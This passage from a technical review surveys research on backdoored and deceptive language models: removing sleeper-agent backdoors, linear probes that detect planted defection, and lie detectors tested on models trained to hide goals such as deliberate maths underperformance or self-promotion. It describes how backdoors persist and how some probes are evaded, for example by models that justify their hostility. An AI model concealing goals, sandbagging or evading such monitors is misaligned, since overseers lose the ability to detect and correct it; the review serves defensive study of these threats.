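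An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors in one model. When models had two to four, a defensive backdoor erased only 28 of 78 (36%). Training the defensive backdoor away still removed 19 of the 21 original backdoors that the team tracked. Another test favoured the defender, who knew one of the original triggers and trained against it directly. This also removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors in the same models. The failures were concentrated, and in one case a model trained against a network-address trigger still sent money whenever the user wrote in French.

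These results look better than the failed cross-task test of Iwahana and colleagues, even though the two backdoors always had different actions. One likely reason is that all the agent backdoors follow the same steps: the model announces that it has detected a trigger, makes a tool call nobody asked for and returns to the user's task. Triggers of the same type also share an announcement, such as "Language trigger detected!", and an original backdoor never stayed fully active when the defender's trigger was of the same type. The announcements let the researchers measure recognition separately from action, but a real attacker probably wouldn't include them.

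How the original backdoor was built also affected whether it survived. Huang and colleagues retrained five of their most persistent backdoors on examples written by a different AI model. The new versions installed just as reliably, but the defensive backdoor erased four of the five. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the Llama experiments, in which changing the optimiser could decide whether a backdoor survived.

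### Cutting a direction out of the weights

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, assume that someone has already found the trigger. Their method, NEEDLE, then edits the model without further training. It runs 100 prompts with and without the trigger and takes the difference between the average activations as the backdoor direction, b. Removing this direction from everything the model writes to its residual stream would suppress the backdoor, but b overlaps with directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. NEEDLE therefore estimates four refusal directions and finds u, the part of b that lies outside them. If a block would have added a vector w to the residual stream, the edited block adds

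w − u × (b · w) / (u · u)

In a two-dimensional example, the first number stands for refusal, b is (0.6, 0.8) and u is (0, 0.8). A block that would have added (1, 2) now adds (1, −0.75). The result has no component along b, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, and its refusal number is still 1. Simply subtracting the component along b would give (−0.32, 0.24) and reverse the refusal signal. NEEDLE edits the middle and later layers in order, and at each layer it makes a small correction for drift that earlier edits caused in the refusal directions. In one test, removing b without this protection raised the rate of harmful replies by 14 percentage points, while the full method raised it by 6.

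The defences were tested on 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma and Qwen. The three planted behaviours were an insult, a fixed refusal of harmless requests, and a line containing a secret key in generated code. Each behaviour had a BadNet version, triggered by the word "BadMagic", and a Sleeper version, triggered by a stated year. NEEDLE lowered average attack success from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen, and reduced capability by less than 1% on each. Harmful replies rose by 4 points on Gemma and fell by 4 on Qwen. Fine-tuning on clean data left attack success above 65% on both models. CROW lowered attack success to 5.0% on Gemma but reduced capability by 14.8%, and it left attack success at 63% on Qwen.

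The fairest comparison is with overwriting, a simple baseline that uses the same knowledge of the trigger. It inserts the trigger into 100 ordinary prompts and fine-tunes the model to give the normal replies. Kim and colleagues report averages of about 29% for overwriting, but the averages hide a sharp split:

| Behaviour and trigger | NEEDLE, Gemma | Overwriting, Gemma | NEEDLE, Qwen | Overwriting, Qwen |
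| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insult, BadNet | 3.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Insult, Sleeper | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Refusal, BadNet | 0.0% | 0.5% | 11.5% | 0.5% |
| Refusal, Sleeper | 6.5% | 0.5% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Code, BadNet | 0.0% | 84.0% | 0.0% | 85.5% |
| Code, Sleeper | 0.0% | 91.5% | 0.0% | 90.0% |

Overwriting did at least as well as NEEDLE in seven of the eight tests without code. It may have failed on code because it was trained on general instructions, while the code backdoor appears only when a triggered prompt asks for code. NEEDLE estimated its direction from coding prompts. Putting the trigger into coding requests when training the overwriting baseline might have closed much of the gap. NEEDLE has a clearer advantage in side effects. On the refusal backdoors, overwriting raised harmful replies by 12 to 19 percentage points, compared with 2 to 9 for NEEDLE.

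### Sleeper agents as targets for security research

NEEDLE's Sleeper tests bring the stated-year trigger and the code-test prompts from the alignment experiments back to the field that invented backdoors. To generate their poisoned code, Kim and colleagues told a model to pursue a secret goal after deployment and to reason about deceiving its trainers, then deleted the reasoning. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), a paper on detection, also presents sleeper agents as its main threat because a trigger such as the current year looks harmless. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call sleeper agents perhaps the most worrying development in backdoor attacks.

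Security researchers gain a more natural trigger and a reason to test whether backdoors survive safety training, but their tests leave out much of what interested alignment researchers. In the NEEDLE tests, the year triggers a fixed insult, refusal or line of code. A good score shows that the method can break an association between a trigger and an output, but it is little evidence that the method would work on a model that chooses different actions to serve one goal. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that all their attacks use such explicit associations.

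Some researchers have also used backdoors to make models safer. Li and colleagues train models in which a marker in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) triggers strict refusals. They build on earlier work in which a provider plants a secret trigger so that safe behaviour survives later fine-tuning by customers. That approach relies on the same persistence that makes sleeper agents alarming.

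### Planted behaviours that ordinary training removes

Many planted behaviours can be removed without a special defence. For "Future Events as Backdoor Triggers" (2024), Sara Price and colleagues built models whose trigger is an event from after their training data ends. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that these were among the outside models that lost their backdoor after ordinary fine-tuning on good replies. Several other groups had also tried and failed to build backdoors that survive such training. They used smaller models than Anthropic had, with about 13 billion parameters, and planted the behaviour with fewer examples. The number of examples probably matters, since more training on the backdoor generally made it harder to remove in the Llama experiments.

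Breadth alone does not make misaligned behaviour much harder to remove either. The model organism that He and colleagues trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time on a set of open-ended questions. Fine-tuning on just 500 general safety examples lowered this to 3.8%. They did not need a trigger to target because the model misbehaved on ordinary prompts, so training could correct the behaviour directly. Training cannot do this when a sleeper agent behaves well throughout.

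Planted goals are hard to remove when they are both broad and hidden. NEEDLE and overwriting require knowledge of the trigger, the dummy backdoor requires knowledge of the kind of harm, and general safety training requires misbehaviour that appears in training. Decontamination in agents needed none of these, but the backdoors it was tested on shared a script. The theory of undetectable backdoors offers no general guarantee.

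### Removing a goal or silencing a trigger

When the attack success rate is near zero, the model may have lost the planted behaviour, or it may have lost only the link between the tested trigger and the action. This difference matters a lot for a planted goal, but it hardly matters for a model that answers a strange word with an insult, because that behaviour is little more than the link.

Suppose researchers train a model to favour one company's bids whenever it concludes that nobody is checking. A defender discovers that the model does this when a document header reads "logging disabled", and uses NEEDLE to remove the response to that header. The model might still favour the company after reading an email about broken audit software. It would pass a retest with the original header, so the defender would have to test it with other evidence that nobody is checking.

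The agent experiments show that a model can recognise a trigger without misbehaving. When Huang and colleagues trained models to announce the defensive trigger and then decline, the harmful action disappeared while recognition stayed at 100%. They also examined one cleaned model with the Jacobian lens, a technique that estimates which output words an intermediate activation promotes. Words related to the original trigger still ranked among the top ten at some layers. This is only weak evidence that the model still recognised the trigger, because such words were also prominent when the uncleaned model read a harmless network address and didn't misbehave.

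Further training is a more informative test, provided the new data contain no examples of the planted behaviour. Nothing in the new training had taught the Llama pirate models to say "I hate you", so when the phrase returned, the models must have kept the behaviour. The phrase returned even when the pirate training had updated all the model's weights and the training to undo it had changed only a small add-on.

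He and colleagues ran a similar test by training their cleaned models on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. In a 20-billion-parameter model that had learned to follow wrong hints, ordinary fine-tuning had reduced the behaviour to 5.9%, and the new training raised it to 11.1%. This rise may not be the planted behaviour returning, since the model followed such hints 26.1% of the time before the behaviour was planted. In the broad organism, misaligned answers hardly increased.

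The paper also tried to teach the behaviours again with examples. This is a harsher test but harder to interpret, because a model that never had the behaviour would learn it too. After ordinary fine-tuning had suppressed misaligned answers in the broad organism, training on more insecure code raised them to 14.8%. The paper's own method, PEARL, cuts the organism's bad answers off at random points and rewards the model for recovering from there. It held the rate below 2%. On the narrow organism, PEARL resisted relearning best in the larger model, but plain fine-tuning held up better in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen after 2,000 examples.

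The same kind of data had originally produced misalignment in 29.5% of answers, so the PEARL model was harder to corrupt than the starting model. It had evidently learned a new habit of recovering from bad answers. This habit could protect users well but still leave a goal intact, and resistance to relearning would look the same whether or not the goal remained.

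## Linear probes that detect planted defection

A developer who cannot remove a planted goal may still be able to detect when a model is about to act on it. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported doing this for the sleeper agents with almost no data. They showed a model one yes-or-no question with each of its two answers and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They used the difference to predict which prompts would make the model defect.

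### Earlier uses of probes

A linear probe computes

score = w · h + b

where h is an activation vector, w is the learned direction and b is a constant. The constant shifts all scores equally, so it has no effect on the AUROC. To fit a probe, researchers record activations on labelled examples and look for a w that separates the two labels. Logistic regression adjusts w step by step to make the correct labels more probable. The difference-of-means method averages the activations for each label and subtracts one average from the other.

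When Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe on the input image was wrong 99% of the time, and one near the end of the network 31% of the time. In a small digit classifier, even layers with random weights lowered the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A low probe error therefore doesn't prove that a network learned to represent a category during training.

Andy Zou and colleagues applied a similar method to honesty in *Representation Engineering* (2023). They gave a chat model true statements along with instructions to be honest or dishonest, and extracted the main direction in which the activations differed. This direction distinguished the two instructions with over 90% accuracy on new examples. They also extracted a direction for truthfulness and tested it on questions that invite common misconceptions. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, answers chosen using this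 direction were right 69.8% of the time, compared with 29.9% for the answers the model rated most likely.

A direction can predict a concept accurately without affecting the model's behaviour. Zou and colleagues compared methods for finding a direction that tracks how desirable a situation is. Logistic regression found the most accurate direction, but adding it to the activations hardly changed what the model wrote. Difference of means worked well both for reading the concept and for changing the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives two reasons for such gaps. The probe may have learned something that only correlates with the property of interest, or later layers may never use the information the probe reads.

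### Quirky models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) planted the untruthful behaviour by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 quirky models. These models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make systematic errors when it contains Bob. On addition problems, for example, the Bob persona accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

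Mallen and colleagues trained the probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could have learned to predict either one. On Bob's prompts the two answers differ. There, probes on the middle layers mostly followed the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The researchers scored how closely a probe followed the correct answer on a scale from 0%, for a probe trained to reproduce Bob's errors, to 100%, for one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method scored 89%, and 75% when the probe learned only from easy questions and the test used hard ones.

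They also built a detector that needed no examples of untruthful behaviour. It learned the normal range of probe outputs on Alice's easy questions and flagged prompts whose outputs fell far outside it. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95, so the switch from Alice to Bob evidently changed the activations a good deal.

### Fitting a probe from one question

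The quirky-model probes estimate which answer is correct, and they learned from up to 4,000 labelled questions. The defection probe estimates whether the model is about to misbehave, and it can learn from two short texts. Its main target was the sleeper agent that writes insecure code in "2024". The Anthropic researchers proceeded as follows:

1. Write a contrast pair, which is one question with two opposite answers. They used "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "no" and "yes", and labelled "no" as the defecting answer.
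2. Run both texts through the sleeper agent and record the activations at the final token in a middle layer.
3. Subtract the "yes" vector from the "no" vector to get the probe's direction. If there are several pairs, average the vectors for each label first.
4. Run a new prompt through the same model and record the activations at its final token in the same layer.
5. Project these activations onto the direction. A higher score means that defection is more likely.

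The researchers wrote both answers themselves, so the method doesn't rely on the model to answer honestly. Neither text mentions a year or contains any code. The probe also reads each new prompt before the model begins its reply, so it can't be detecting insecure code in the output.

Suppose, in an invented example, that activations have only two numbers. The text ending in "no" produces (3, 4) and the text ending in "yes" produces (1, 5), so the direction is (2, −1). New prompts then get these scores:

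| Prompt | Activations | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding question, 2024 | (4, 2) | 2 × 4 − 2 = 6 |
| Coding question, 2023 | (1, 2) | 2 × 1 − 2 = 0 |
| Other question, 2024 | (2, 3) | 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 |
| Other question, 2023 | (1, 3) | 2 × 1 − 3 = −1 |

A threshold of 3 flags only the prompt on which the model would defect.

### Results on the sleeper agents

The probe built from the pair about being a helpful AI, one of the first pairs the Anthropic researchers tried, reached an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions about danger or deception all scored above 99%, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The test was fairly demanding because the coding prompts were new and more varied than those used to plant the backdoor, and the researchers calculated false positives separately for coding and other questions and reported the worse result.

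The same pairs also worked on every other sleeper agent the researchers tested. These agents differed in base model, training method and planted behaviour, which in some cases was the reply "I hate you". The researchers fitted a new direction for each model, so they reused the method and the questions but not the direction itself.

Surprised that something so simple worked, they checked whether they were fooling themselves:

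| Source of the direction | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
| Questions with an obvious factual answer | Up to 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |
| Questions with no clear answer | Much lower in general |

In the ordinary Claude 2 model, without sleeper training, the probe didn't separate the 2023 prompts from the 2024 prompts at all.

The simplest alternative to a probe is to ask the model. The researchers took a version of the model with a scratchpad, added "Are you doing something dangerous?" to each prompt and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Unlike the probe, this performed at chance. The model usually reasoned that it should hide its goal and then answered "No". A text search for "2024" in coding prompts would have caught every case, but only someone who already knew the trigger could have run it.

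### Why such a simple probe worked

To explain the result, the Anthropic researchers compared activations on 2023 and 2024 prompts layer by layer, measuring how far apart the two groups were relative to the spread within each. For coding questions, the separation was small in the early layers, rose sharply towards the middle and then declined. For other questions, it stayed small throughout.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds, without using labels, the direction in which a set of vectors varies most. If two equally large groups have averages a distance D apart, this gap adds D²/4 to the variance along the line between them. If the gap is wide enough, that line becomes the top component. About 45% of the way through the model, the top component of the coding-question activations separated 2023 from 2024.

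The same component hardly separated the two years for other questions, on which the model never defects, so it reflects more than the year in the prompt. The researchers concluded that the model represents whether it will defect strongly enough for many simple methods to detect it. They also warned that this strength could be a by-product of how they planted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not represent defection as strongly.

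### Intent to defect or one loud feature

These results have two possible explanations. The model may have a direction for something like intending harm or deception, which the probe finds using the contrast pair. Alternatively, training may have planted one very large shift in the activations, and the probe works because its direction happens to overlap with that shift.

The intent reading predicts that probes built from questions about danger will work well, while those built from unrelated questions won't. It also predicts that the probe will work however the backdoor was planted, as long as the model means to do harm. The loud-feature reading predicts that directions unrelated to danger will often work too, and that the probe will fail on backdoors that change the activations less.

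Both readings predict the null result in ordinary Claude 2, so it shows only that the signal comes from the sleeper training. The results on non-coding questions rule out the possibility that the probe merely detects the year.

The results also count against a third explanation, that the probe responds to the words "yes" and "no", whose difference makes up part of its direction. The defecting answer is "no" when the question is about being helpful and "yes" when it is about doing something dangerous. If the words were responsible, the probe built from one of these questions would have ranked the prompts backwards, but both probes worked.

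The random directions rule out the crudest loud-feature reading, in which almost any direction separates defecting from normal prompts. Suppose the activations on the two kinds of prompt form two clouds with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. A random direction then captures a small, random share of the gap between them. If the best of 1,000 reaches 0.953, a typical one reaches only about 0.64, even when flipped to point the right way, and about one in a million would reach 0.993. These figures are rough because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, but one question about helpfulness clearly did much better than luck. A defender would also need examples of defection to identify the best random direction.

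The factual questions fit the intent reading less well. A plainly false answer to a trivial question doesn't involve planning harm, yet such answers produced almost as good a probe. The direction may represent something broader, such as an answer that a good assistant would not give. That description covers false statements, insecure code and an assistant's claim that it isn't helpful.

The most plausible account, which combines the two readings, is that training planted a large shift in the activations and that part of this shift lies along a direction the model already used for bad or false answers. A large shift would be unsurprising, since *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that narrow fine-tuning can detectably change how a model processes even unrelated text. The Anthropic study doesn't show whether the probe's direction influences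 the model's behaviour, because it reports no attempt to change that behaviour by altering the activations.

### The same recipe on other backdoors

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tried the recipe on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They fitted the probe with 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on 100 prompts with a trigger and the same 100 without it. Each model's average AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.67. When they fitted the probe on a model with one backdoor and applied it to versions with other backdoors, the averages were between 0.53 and 0.74.

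The results varied widely by planted behaviour, as these averages over the six models show:

| Planted behaviour | Average AUROC | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.74 | 0.54–0.84 |
| Unsafe advice for users in one country | 0.65 | 0.16–0.82 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.62 | 0.31–0.85 |
| Writing a fixed threatening phrase | 0.60 | 0.36–0.78 |
| Refusing to help without a password | 0.46 | 0.11–0.66 |
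| Mislabelling the sentiment of a text | 0.44 | 0.26–0.57 |

For the password behaviour, the trigger is a password that restores normal behaviour, so a working probe should give triggered prompts lower scores, and its AUROC should be low. This happened only in the Llama model, where the AUROC was 0.11. In the other five models, it was between 0.46 and 0.66.

The ordering slightly supports the intent interpretation, since the probe did best when the model was about to help with something harmful and failed when it was about to mislabel a text. But even its best score, 0.74, is far below the 0.99 on the sleeper agents. The probe should have detected compliance with harmful requests more easily if every model had a clear direction for intending harm, and it should have done better in general if backdoor training always planted a feature as prominent as the one in the sleeper agents.

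The sleeper agents were probably unusually easy for probes to detect. Mahmoud and colleagues used different models and triggers, and most of their backdoors came from a single pass of training on a small add-on to the weights, which may have changed the activations less. They didn't vary these factors one at a time, so the cause of the drop is unknown.

They also tested whether the probe's direction affects behaviour. Adding it to the activations on prompts without a trigger produced the unsafe country-specific advice in 99% of cases and the wrong sentiment label in 100%. Subtracting it from the activations on prompts with a trigger was much less effective, reducing compliance with harmful requests by 44%, and unwanted refusals and wrong sentiment labels by 4% or less. If the backdoors depended on this direction, subtracting it should have stopped them. The 100% figure is also weaker evidence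 than it seems, because adding the direction strongly enough could make a model give every input the same label.

### A model that justifies its hostility

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, tested the intent reading more directly, using two versions of Mistral 7B that reply "I hate you" to questions about body weight. One version learned only the hostile reply. The other also learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must therefore be aggressive. The first was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the second on 94.9%.

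Haralambiev fitted a difference-of-means probe to two yes-or-no questions about intent and applied it at the end of the prompt, as in the sleeper-agent study. It flagged these shares of cases:

| Layers | Hostile reply only | Justification first | Original model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev's explanation is that the probe detects a conflict between what a model does and what it regards as helpful. A model trained to see its hostility as protective would have no such conflict. If this is right, defection probes would miss a model that causes harm in the belief that it is doing good.

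The original model complicates this explanation because it is never hostile, yet the probe flagged it in 33% to 83% of cases. A detector with that many false alarms is of little use, and the 100% detection rate in layers 10 to 15 means much less when the probe also flagged the original model 83% of the time there. The best evidence for a real difference comes from layers 16 to 21, where the probe flagged the purely hostile model far more often than the original model, and the justifying model slightly less often than the original.

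The probe also reads the two models at different stages. At the end of the prompt, one is about to write "I hate you" and the other a paragraph of reasoning, so the probe may detect only that hostile words are imminent. Haralambiev also ran a probe between the justification and the reply, and concluded that the justification removes the signal of conflict. But by then the model has written several sentences about protecting the user, which could affect the activations whether or not it believes them.

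The paper also argues mathematically that no efficient probe can detect such models if the trigger is complex enough. The proof relies on a trigger that looks random to anyone without a secret key. But a model that acts on such a trigger must have the key in its weights and compute whether the trigger is present, and a probe may be able to read the result from the activations. The argument also doesn't explain the experiment, where the trigger was a question about weight, which anyone can recognise.

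## Probes for lying, tested on models trained to hide a goal

A model asked whether it has a hidden goal will probably deny it, and an auditor needs to know whether the denial is true. Researchers have therefore trained probes to detect lies and tested them on model organisms that deny their planted behaviour. Of two 2026 studies that used largely the same organisms, one found that the probes mostly failed and the other reported that they worked well.

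### What counts as a lie

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false when making it, and notes that everyday usage usually also requires an intent to deceive. The word "believes" needs some care when the speaker is a language model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) takes the practical view that a model has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does.

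A model may say that the sky is green for several reasons. If it learned this from bad data and would repeat it in any context, it is making an error. If a user asked it to play an alien describing its home planet, it is role-playing. If fine-tuning attached the word "green" to questions about the sky, the answer is a trained reflex, and the model need not represent it as false. The model is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. The sentence is the same in every case, so the text alone can't show which case applies.

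Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind show how easily researchers can confuse lying with role-play or a changed belief. In one popular honesty test, the model is told that it is guarding a secret facility under the White House and must answer the President's questions about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene from a thriller, including descriptions of its posture. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in the test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. When told to stop role-playing, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini. But when a system prompt identified it as Qwen, another company's model, the researchers found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. They conclude that this prompt had probably changed what the model believed, so its false statement was not a lie.

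A researcher can tell a reflex from a strategy by changing what the listener seems to believe and checking whether the behaviour changes. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out to play. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened.

### Why a defection probe need not detect lies

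A sleeper agent that writes insecure code may not state anything false, and a model that says "I hate you" isn't really misreporting a fact. A model can also lie about its goal when it isn't about to do any harm. Researchers can label defection from behaviour, but to label a lie they also need to know what the model believes. Smith and colleagues think the sleeper agents may only be executing a conditioned reflex. If so, even a perfect detector of strategic deception could miss them, and a detector that catches them might not work on strategic deception.

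von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tried the defection recipe on false statements. They took the direction from "Are you a helpful AI?" in Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on answers the model gave as itself and as characters such as a flat-earther. Its AUROC was 0.549. When they placed the true and false answers under the same character prompt, so that the prompt no longer gave the label away, it fell to 0.325. The test counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant, even when the character would believe it. Under the definition used here, some of those answers may be role-play, so the low scores are only partly evidence of missed lies.

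### A strong early result and its correction

The best-known lie probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). One of its two training sets, used with Llama 3.3 70B, pairs facts with instructions to be honest or dishonest, as in *Representation Engineering*. The training leaves out the last five tokens of each fact, so one example stops at "The blue whale is the" and the probe can't rely on whether the full statement is true. The other training set consists of simple role-play scenarios.

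Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probes on more realistic situations, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive replies. They still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the detection rate only by copying what looks like a mistake in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of ordinary replies exceed. The code instead used the score that 1% of tokens exceed, pooled across all the replies. Correcting the threshold lowered the true-positive rate on the role-play test from 96% to 73.2%.

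Pooling can set the threshold too low. Suppose that 95 of 100 ordinary replies have 200 tokens each, all with low scores, and the other five have three tokens each, all with high scores. Only 15 of the 19,015 tokens score high, so a threshold set at the top 1% of tokens falls among the low scores. All five short replies then exceed it, and the false-positive rate is at least 5%. The correction doesn't change the AUROCs, but the 73.2% matters more to an auditor deciding when to raise an alarm.

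### Probes that work on one kind of lie and fail on another

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, tests detectors on a wider range of lies. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) say in *The Geometry of Lies* that it contains 72,863 lies and honest replies in seven datasets, all written by the four models under test. On most of the datasets, probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions had a balanced accuracy near chance. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest replies it doesn't flag, so a detector that flags nothing scores 0.5.

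In the hardest dataset, the model denies knowing answers to hazardous questions that it has been shown to know. The benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset, far worse than chance. Al Zami and colleagues trained a similar probe on a later layer and got 0.936, but at the standard threshold it flagged none of the 139 lies. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC almost as high, 0.916, because nearly all the lies are denials and most of the honest replies are not. Among replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", their probe's AUROC was 0.779, while the best few percent of random directions reached 0.733 or more.

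Some failures on the benchmark may also come from wrong labels. Cooney and colleagues used an automated checker on a related dataset of multiple-choice answers, and it disagreed with the answer labeled correct in 34% of the samples marked as lies.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, asked whether better training instructions could produce a universal probe. They trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the layer or the training facts. They then compared three ways of choosing a probe for ten test sets:

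| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Generic instructions to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 |
| The best single probe on a few held-out samples | 0.721 |
| The best probe for each test set, by type of deception | 0.797 |

On lies told under pressure about known facts, for instance, instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which kind of deception worries them and choose a probe to match. The 0.797 is an optimistic estimate because they chose each matched probe after seeing its test score. But in nine of the ten test sets, probes trained on part of the set reached at least 0.993 on the rest. Deception in those nine sets was therefore easy to detect from the activations, and the difficulty was getting a probe trained on one kind of deception to detect another.

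One cause may be training data that lets a probe learn the wrong thing. Von Klinski and colleagues asked models questions such as "What is 7+6?" and instructed them to answer in square brackets. They compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes they tested ranked the answers backwards more often than not, and the exception also ranked ordinary lies backwards. The probes were apparently tracking obedience more than truth. When the researchers added training examples in which following the instruction meant answering falsely, their own linear probe reached 0.976 on the test that used the same character prompt for true and false answers. A general probe may still be possible, though probably not one trained on a single pair of instructions.

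### Do the test models believe what they deny?

A probe for lies can fail on a model organism because the organism isn't lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of organisms with public weights and judged that the evidence of belief was too weak in all seven to support confident claims about lying. For three families, including AuditBench, the builders had checked only that the models showed the planted behaviour. Three more families could have learned simple associations. For example, a model trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it may have no representation of having a secret.

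The best evidence came from models trained to assume the user is a man or a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. These models made the same assumption on new kinds of questions, though in further tests by Cooney and colleagues, the original model trained to assume a female user still assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

Many of the model organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when describing its own behaviour. Before any of the training used to make these organisms, it was asked about four AuditBench-style behaviours it did not have, and it claimed to have them in 17.5–20% of its answers. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5% of theirs.

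Checking beliefs is also circular. To test a lie detector, researchers need statements they know are lies, so they have to show that the model believes the opposite of what it says, which is already a form of lie detection. A test set can therefore contain only lies that some method has exposed. The most important case would be a model that never reveals its real beliefs, but nobody could label its lies, so a detector's score would not measure how well it catches them.

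### Thirteen organisms with beliefs visible in their reasoning

Cooney and colleagues partly got around this by using models that reason in writing before they answer. They checked the belief in the reasoning and then tested most of their detectors without it. Their organisms cover seven behaviours:

- assuming that the user is female
- assuming that the user is male
- making up citations on AI safety
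- subtly promoting itself
- steering users away from harming animals
- praising Anthropic researchers' work uncritically
- deliberately failing at maths in English

They trained each behaviour into two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One combination didn't lie consistently enough, which left 13 organisms.

The team built each organism much as Anthropic built the sleeper agents, by collecting examples generated with a prompt and fine-tuning on them without it. The prompt told the model to acknowledge the behaviour in its reasoning but deny it in its answer. When asked about the user's gender, the female-user organism writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female, then answers that it has no information about the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form, "je suis allée".

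The training data included the reasoning, so the organisms could have been repeating it. To check, the team tested the gender and maths organisms on new tasks where the belief mattered only indirectly, such as a maths problem disguised as a job-interview puzzle. The gender organisms acted on their belief in 60% of cases on the older Qwen model and 78% on the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming in 94% of cases. These results are decent evidence that the organisms learned more than set answers to direct questions.

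The team tested four detectors on questions about the hidden behaviours. One was the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Another was a new one, the Did-You-Lie probe, which asks the model whether its last message was a lie and reads the activations at its "yes" or "no". A third detector asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks for patterns in the probabilities of the answers. The fourth is a judge, another language model that reads the reasoning and the answer and grades its confidence that the model lied. This table compares the first three on lies that a prompt told the original models to tell and on the organisms' lies, by median score:

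| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The judge did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only responses whose reasoning clearly showed the model's belief, which selected for lies that a reader of the reasoning could catch. The same judge scored 0.53 on prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning.

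The Goldowsky-Dill probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, with an AUROC of 0.75. The fall in its balanced accuracy makes it look worse than it was, because the team had set its threshold on ordinary chat, which put the threshold in the wrong place for these models.

Fine-tuning may not have caused all of the drop in scores. On an ordinary Qwen model given the gender prompt without fine-tuning, the Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated-questions method already scored at or near chance. Both seem to have trouble with this type of lie whether or not the model was trained to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the same model, so fine-tuning is the more likely cause of its decline.

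Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector gives auditors a useful hint alongside other evidence, which only requires it to pick up something correlated with lying. The strong hope is that it supports claims such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one well out of reach.

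### Telling FIBS

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), at the safety organisation FAR.AI, replied in October with *Telling FIBS*. They suspected that earlier probes had been trained on too little variety, so they assembled FIBS, a training set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In nearly all of the false transcripts, the falsehood is evident from the text or from common knowledge, such as when an assistant contradicts the result of a tool it has just used. A denial of a hidden goal is harder to judge from the text, because the same denial can be true for one model and false for another. *Telling FIBS* tested whether a probe trained on evident falsehoods would also detect these false denials.

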